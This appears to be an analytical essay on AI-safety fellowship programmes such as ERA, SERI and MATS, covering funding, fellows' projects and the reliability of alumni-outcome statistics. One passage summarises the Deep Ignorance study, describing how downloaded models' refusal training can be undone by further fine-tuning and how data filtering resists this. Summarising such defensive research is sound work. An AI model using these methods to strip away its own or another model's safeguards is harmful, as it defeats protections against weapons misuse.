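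Groups like this one can now get help from Kairos, which Open Philanthropy chose as its successor in July 2025 because it expected Kairos to give organisers more active support. Kairos had been supporting about 15 organisers a semester through its Pathfinder programme, and by summer 2026 it was supporting more than 100. It then announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. That is almost five times what the funder had recommended for the four older programmes between 2019 and 2025, though campus groups are only part of the work it covers.

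Kairos is enthusiastic about students again because it thinks they become useful faster than they used to. It once estimated that its most promising participants would take one to three years to have an effect, and now estimates five to nine months. Part of the reason is that more people are taking risks such as dropping out of university to work on AI safety. This may be good for the field in the short run, but the students suffer most of the consequences if it goes wrong.

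Kairos also argued in 2026 that AI safety now had a greater shortage of generalists (people who can manage projects and start organisations) than of researchers. This fits with ERA's interest in entrepreneurs and, if correct, weakens the case for the original model, in which nearly every fellow spent the summer writing a paper.

The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which has funding from Kairos, is trying to start groups at universities that don't have one. Its organisers found that only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States had a group. They want to find capable students, persuade them to found one and, if necessary, do some of the early organising for them. They cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which a university group was the most common influence on respondents' careers. That is encouraging, though people who join such groups may already have been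 planning to enter the field.

A club that outsiders have planned, funded and partly organised is student-led only in a limited sense. But a club that students start by themselves may not survive their graduation, because the next committee may not care as much. New York University had an AI safety group in 2023, but in 2026 the university was on the Seeding Initiative's list of places to look for a founder, which suggests that the group had not lasted.

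## What became of the research and the fellows

The programmes' research ranges from forum posts to an experiment in which a team trained several AI models from scratch. Not all of it went through peer review, which Edwards had found lacking in forum posts. Skipping peer review is sometimes reasonable, since an official deciding how to regulate DNA orders needs a clear briefing soon and a journal article can take two years.

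Six projects illustrate the variety. In the table, a preprint is a paper that its authors post online without waiting for peer review.

| Project | Programme | Form | How much the fellowship can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | CERI, 2022 | Policy briefing | Most of it |
| Ways of reducing nuclear risk | CERI, 2022 | Posts on the EA Forum | Most of it |
| How AI could learn what imperfect people want | SERI, 2021 | Preprint | Nearly all of it |
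| Diets after a loss of sunlight | SERI, 2021 | Peer-reviewed article | A small part of a longer research effort |
| The UN's role in governing AI | ERA, 2023 | UN University working paper | A share, with a co-author and two institutes |
| Removing dangerous text from AI training data | ERA, 2025 | Preprint, with models and code | Some support for one of two lead authors |

### Pandemics, nuclear war and food

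Pálya and Delaney spent their summer at CERI studying whether existing technology was good enough for synthetic DNA companies to follow the guidance on screening their orders. According to CSER, whose researchers and affiliates mentored several fellows that year, the pair compared two techniques. List-based screening checks an order against sequences from known pathogens. The other technique uses machine learning to predict what a sequence does, which could in principle catch a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed. Both have become harder to apply because customers can now join strands of only about 50 base pairs, or make DNA on a benchtop machine instead of ordering it.

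Pálya and Delaney wrote a policy briefing and began preparing an academic review paper. CERI deserves much of the credit, since it paid them both and arranged their supervision. But such a briefing is useful only if a DNA company or a regulator acts on it.

Peter Rautenbach, another CERI fellow that summer, looked at what could go wrong if nuclear powers used machine learning in their early warning systems. He concluded that technical flaws could worsen old problems such as false alarms, in ways operators would find hard to notice. He recommended training operators to understand the systems' limits.

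Sarah Weiler also worked on nuclear risk in 2022, but more broadly. She surveyed and evaluated approaches to preventing a nuclear catastrophe and published the results in a series of EA Forum posts, the format CERI had intended for most projects. ERA reported that staff from CSER and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, later contacted her about a joint project. Weiler thought this would have been very unlikely without the fellowship.

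ALLFED also played a large part in the most conventional academic success of the six. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative featured a 2021 student project on diets after a sudden loss of sunlight, and a peer-reviewed article with the same title, *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, appeared in *Nutrients* the following January. Pham, García Martínez and colleagues (2022) imagined a nuclear war that throws 150 million tonnes of soot into the sky in May, when northern food stocks are near their lowest, and worked out what people could eat in the following months. The diet would start with stored grain and slaughtered livestock, then shift mainly to potatoes, and later to crops from greenhouses and warmer regions, with seaweed and protein from methane-eating bacteria.

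They found that people could live on 2,100 kilocalories a day from these foods without any life-threatening deficiency, although they would gradually run short of vitamins D, E and K. This conclusion depends on countries quickly sharing food and technology, which would be hard to arrange after a nuclear war. The fellow was presumably one of the six authors, but most of them worked for ALLFED, and some had published on such foods for years. SERI may have paid for a useful summer of work on the project, but ALLFED would probably have continued this research without it.

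### Three projects on AI

SERI can claim much more credit for a 2021 project by Sage Bergerson, who thanked SERI and BERI for their support. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021) reviewed methods for an AI system to work out what people want by watching them interact. This is difficult because people make mistakes. If a driver misses a turning, a system that assumes perfect competence will conclude that the driver wanted to take the longer route.

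The most successful way to handle random mistakes was the maximum entropy method, which assumes that people are more likely, but never certain, to do what benefits them. The probability of a course of action τ is proportional to e^R(τ), where R(τ) is its total reward, so one worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The method works less well for biases, which push people in the same direction every time.

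Bergerson also found that the Nash equilibrium, the usual model of how people respond to one another, described real behaviour poorly. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy, and finding one takes more reasoning than most people manage. Looser versions that allow for errors were more accurate. The review contains no new experiments, which is reasonable for a ten-week project by one person. It may have been most useful as a way for Bergerson to learn the field.

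Claire Dennis arrived at ERA in 2023 with a master's degree from Princeton, where she had worked on climate and AI policy. That September the UN University published *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a working paper she wrote with Jason Hausenloy. They argued that the UN could not simply copy an existing institution such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most of the expertise and computing power belonged to a few companies, mainly American, so the UN was badly placed to write or enforce technical rules. They thought the UN should instead build agreement on norms, help poorer countries take part, and support national governments in passing binding laws.

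They recommended that a new UN advisory body call for a halt to the open release of the most advanced models until the world had agreed how to take such risks. On their most ambitious timetable, the UN would have announced a worldwide consultation in the month the paper came out and produced a draft Universal Declaration on AI the following year.

The paper lists Dennis's affiliation as Princeton, and its acknowledgements name nine people but not ERA. According to ERA's own account, she worked on the report as a fellow, with collaborators at the UN University and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. She also used the summer to learn about a field she had only recently entered. ERA probably helped her finish the report and meet people, but she was already qualified to write it.

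The most technically ambitious project also dealt with the problem of openly released models, but tried to make them safer instead of stopping their release. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the model can undo this with a few hundred steps of further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would be safer if it had never been trained on the dangerous material.

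The team first used a filter that needed little computing power and flagged any document containing two or more words from a list of biological terms. The stricter version of their method removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training documents. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classed as harmless. The team then used the filtered text to train models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. As a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, they used a public multiple-choice test on related but harmless biology.

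The filtered models did badly on this test but as well as before on unrelated ones. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, over ten times as much as models with the older safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Combining extra training with supplied information defeated every defence the team tried. O'Brien and colleagues accepted that anyone able to run a hundred steps of training could run many more. They thought collecting good enough text might be the greater obstacle, since their dataset and test had cost over $200,000 to make.

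Kyle O'Brien, one of the two lead authors, acknowledged partial financial support from ERA. The paper cannot be credited to ERA alone, because the original idea came from Stella Biderman at the research group EleutherAI, several authors came from the UK AI Security Institute, and a cloud computing company donated processors. However, a 2025 fellow, presumably O'Brien, wrote in a testimonial for ERA that the programme had "a big counterfactual impact" on the project and how the team publicised it. The fellow said that advice from ERA's staff, speakers and other fellows had persuaded them to concentrate on reaching people at the leading AI companies. The testimonial is believable and specific, but it is stronger evidence that ERA helped the paper find readers than that it improved the experiments.

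The fellowships deserve the largest share of the credit for projects that one or two people could finish in a summer. Larger projects needed an organisation with its own staff, data and money. A few well-timed weeks of support may still have mattered a great deal to those projects, but a list of publications cannot show this.

### SERI's own research

SERI has also published research outside its summer fellowship. Its *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades* collects 19 papers from its 2023 conference. Edwards asked whether climate change was ungovernable, and Florian Ulrich Jehn considered a nuclear winter in a world whose environment was already damaged. Only two of the 19 titles mention AI, and one of those papers is about fairness, the kind of present-day problem that critics accused the field of ignoring.

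Luby was also the principal investigator of a study of cascading risks, in which one disaster sets off or worsens another. Trond Arne Undheim, a research fellow employed at Stanford rather than a summer student, ran it day to day. *Scenarios 2075* (Undheim, 2023) presents five scenarios for the next half-century and a survey of 145 experts. The experts did not think 2075 was a relevant date for human extinction, but were strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond. They worried most about technology, especially AI combined with biotechnology.

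A peer-reviewed article, *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (Undheim and Ahmad, 2024), followed in March 2024. It projected 19 measures of growth or decline to 2075 and combined them to see how one shock might worsen the next. Forecasts this long depend heavily on their assumptions, so the scenarios are more useful for noticing connections than for prediction.

The survey records what one sample of experts believed in 2023, and AI has advanced quickly since. Still, their answers differ greatly from ERA's 2026 statement that the next two or three years could be critical.

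### Where ERA's fellows went

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 former fellows who work on risks from advanced AI. Four are at the Centre for the Governance of AI, three at the UK AI Security Institute, and others at organisations such as RAND and Apollo Research. ERA has supported over 200 people, so the list covers less than 14 per cent of them. ERA chose the names as examples, and many more of its alumni may work in the field, so this percentage is not a success rate. The list is slightly out of date. It places Dennis at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but a profile on the same page places her at Microsoft, working on AI governance.

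The list covers only AI, so it omits people who succeeded in other fields. When ERA published Weiler's story, she was a data scientist at the European Commission working on early warnings of conflict, which is close to what she studied at CERI but would not qualify her for the list. Delaney, who moved from DNA screening to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is on it. So is Mukobi, the founder of SAIA, whom a Stanford student group could claim at least as fairly. Catherine Brewer, who studied government surveillance at CERI after one year at Oxford, now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds most of these programmes.

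When ERA published six alumni stories, it wrote that they were not a representative sample or meant as proof of impact. It said it was carrying out a separate evaluation and might publish it. ERA's alumni page has a dozen testimonials but no evaluation.

Two of the six stories show why a former fellow's job is a poor guide to what the programme did. Before ERA, Iyngkarran Kumar spent most of two years at Durham University learning about existential risk from AI. He organised a reading group and wrote his dissertation on how neural networks work inside. After ERA he became a research assistant at an institute that forecasts the effects of AI, a job he thought he very probably would not have had without the fellowship. ERA may well have got him that job, but he was already interested in the field when he joined the programme.

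Before his ERA fellowship, Charlie Harrison was interested in AI but had done little focused work on existential risk. At ERA he studied whether protesters could slow AI down, using campaigns against genetically modified crops as a comparison. Afterwards he said that a career in existential risk seemed much more viable, but he was unsure whether he would stay in the area. His case is evidence that ERA could change someone's plans, although a count of alumni in AI safety jobs might not include him.

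### The 80 per cent figure at MATS

The MATS programme grew out of SERI. In an advertisement for its summer 2026 programme, Eric Dhan, who works on MATS's operations, wrote that it had helped more than 450 researchers, who had co-authored over 150 papers. He reported that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and 10 per cent had co-founded active start-ups in the field.

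Another MATS notice for the same round gave a figure of about 80 per cent for its alumni in general. The difference in wording matters because about three-quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months, so a figure that counts recent fellows may include some who work in AI safety only because MATS is still paying them. Dhan's version is the better measure because it leaves most of these people out.

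Neither notice explains how many alumni MATS managed to trace. Its 2024 survey shows how much this can matter. MATS heard from 72 people, or 46 per cent of the alumni of its first four programmes, which implies about 157 alumni in total. Of the 72, 78 per cent were working on alignment, which is about 56 people. Nobody knows what the other 85 were doing, so the true share depends on a guess about them:

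| Share of the 85 non-respondents working on alignment | Share of all 157 alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| A quarter | 49% |
| Half | 63% |
| The same as respondents | 78% |
| All | 90% |

The extremes are unlikely. The true share was probably below 78 per cent, because people who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about alignment careers, though people with demanding jobs in the field also ignore surveys. MATS could have narrowed the range by looking up the missing alumni on public career pages.

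The 78 per cent figure also depends on the definition used, since it includes the 29 per cent of respondents who were doing alignment research independently. Some of them may have preferred to work alone, and others may have been looking for a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and had begun to doubt their own value to the field. If only people with an alignment job or internship count, the figure drops to 49 per cent of respondents, and the possible range for all alumni becomes 22 to 76 per cent. That definition is too strict in some cases, because a doctoral student might be doing excellent research without being an employee.

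A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the results, warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to respond. Its text says that 50 to 80 per cent or more work at AI safety organisations, depending on the cohort, but its table gives at least 83 per cent for every cohort. For the most recent cohort, the table gives 94 per cent at an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent at a leading AI company. The categories must overlap almost completely, or there is a coding error. Either way, these results add little support to the 80 per cent figure.

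When asked how MATS had helped, respondents to the same survey most often chose better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). The analysis concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, but this is true only if the two are added together. CERI's and SERI's fellows had put more weight on contacts in 2022, perhaps because their summer programs were shorter and left less time to become better researchers.

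### Why a true 80 per cent would not be enough

Even if MATS traced all its alumni and found that 80 per cent worked in AI safety, this would not measure the programme's effect, because some of them would have done so anyway. The following invented figures describe two programmes, each with 100 fellows, 80 of whom went on to work in the field.

| | Fellows | Would have entered the field anyway | Entered it after the programme |
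|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A: committed | 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Programme A: uncommitted | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| **Programme A: total** | **100** | **74** | **80** |
| Programme B: committed | 40 | 36 | 38 |
| Programme B: uncommitted | 60 | 6 | 42 |
| **Programme B: total** | **100** | **42** | **80** |

Programme A added six people to the field and Programme B added 38, although both could truthfully advertise the same 80 per cent.

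MATS probably resembles Programme A more, since it has always asked for people who already want to work on alignment. In its 2024 survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Before their summer began, fellows at SERI, CHERI and CERI put their chances of a career in existential risk at about 80 per cent. If MATS's scholars were as committed as those fellows and as good at predicting their careers, about 80 per cent of them would have entered the field without MATS.

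A programme like this can still be worth the money if it makes committed people better or faster. The 2024 survey has some evidence that MATS does. It found that 68 per cent of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on LessWrong. Asked about these publications, 78 per cent said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The survey's summary combines the two answers, so that figure includes people who said only "possibly". Only 8 per cent thought MATS had made their publication much better.

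The strongest claims concern new organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus who now runs Apollo Research, said that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS. A founder of Timaeus, another research organisation, thought that something like its research agenda would have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later. One organisation that employs many researchers could matter more than a dozen extra recruits. But both accounts are the founders' own recollections, and Hobbhahn has also been a MATS mentor.

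A few respondents thought MATS had set them back. One, a machine learning engineer, thought they might have learned more engineering by staying in their job. Another came away feeling that they did not belong in the AI safety community, and lost interest. A third would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and was not sure the change was for the better. Evaluators who count only how many people enter the field would record this last case as a success.

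### Applicants near the cut-off

The best practical way to measure a programme's effect is to compare applicants who only just got in with similar applicants who only just missed out. Comparing fellows with all rejected applicants would be much less informative, because many of those rejected were never likely to get a job in the field.

MATS is large enough to attempt this. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of its admissions, reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme. About 600 reached the last stage, where individual mentors ranked them. MATS then made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. The comparison would be between the lowest-ranked people with offers and those who stayed on the waiting list.

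The comparison works only if luck plays a large part in who falls just above or below the admission cutoff, and it probably does. In three earlier cohorts, the information in people's applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in how mentors later rated them. A commercial coding test helped predict who got in, but not how well they did after that. These results suggest that MATS cannot reliably tell its 115th choice from its 125th, but they cover only people who were admitted, so they don't mean that it chooses at random from all 2,200 applicants.

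MATS would have to save each mentor's ranking and record applicants' career plans before making offers. Since each mentor ranks applicants separately, it should compare people who applied to the same mentor. It would then look up everyone's work two or three years later, using public sources where possible, so that the result did not depend on who answered a survey.

Some applicants reapply, which complicates any comparison between those admitted and those who just missed out. According to *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26 per cent of the 2026 applicants had applied before. Of these, 15.2 per cent were ranked by at least one mentor, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-time applicants. Some people who just missed out in one year will therefore attend in the next, which will shrink the gap between the two groups. MATS should not simply move these people into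 the admitted group, because those who try again are probably the most determined.

A study comparing applicants just above and just below the admission line should keep everyone in their original group and adjust the result for those admitted later. Suppose that 80 per cent of those just above the line and 65 per cent of those just below it end up in AI safety, a gap of 15 percentage points. If everyone above the line attended and a quarter of those below it got in later, the groups' attendance rates differed by 75 percentage points. Dividing 15 by 0.75 gives an estimated effect of 20 percentage points for those whose attendance depended on the original decision.

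The small sample size is a bigger problem. With 60 people in each group, the 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Combining four similar rounds would cut the margin to about 8 points. ERA has about two dozen fellows in a cohort, so it would need many years to collect that much data on its own. Pooling results with Pivotal and XLab could shorten that time if all three programs recorded the same information.

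Rejected applicants may join another fellowship. The comparison would then measure how much better MATS is than the next best option, which is what a donor choosing between programmes needs to know, but it would underestimate what the programmes achieve together. It would also apply only to applicants near the admissions cutoff. The strongest applicants might gain less because they have other offers, or more because they can make better use of a good mentor.

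A lottery would remove most of the remaining doubt about whether the groups were alike. A programme could admit its clear favourites and draw lots for the last 20 places among 40 applicants it could not confidently rank. This would lower the quality of the intake only slightly if rankings near the cutoff are as unreliable as they seem, but the organisers would have to tell 20 good applicants that they had lost a draw.
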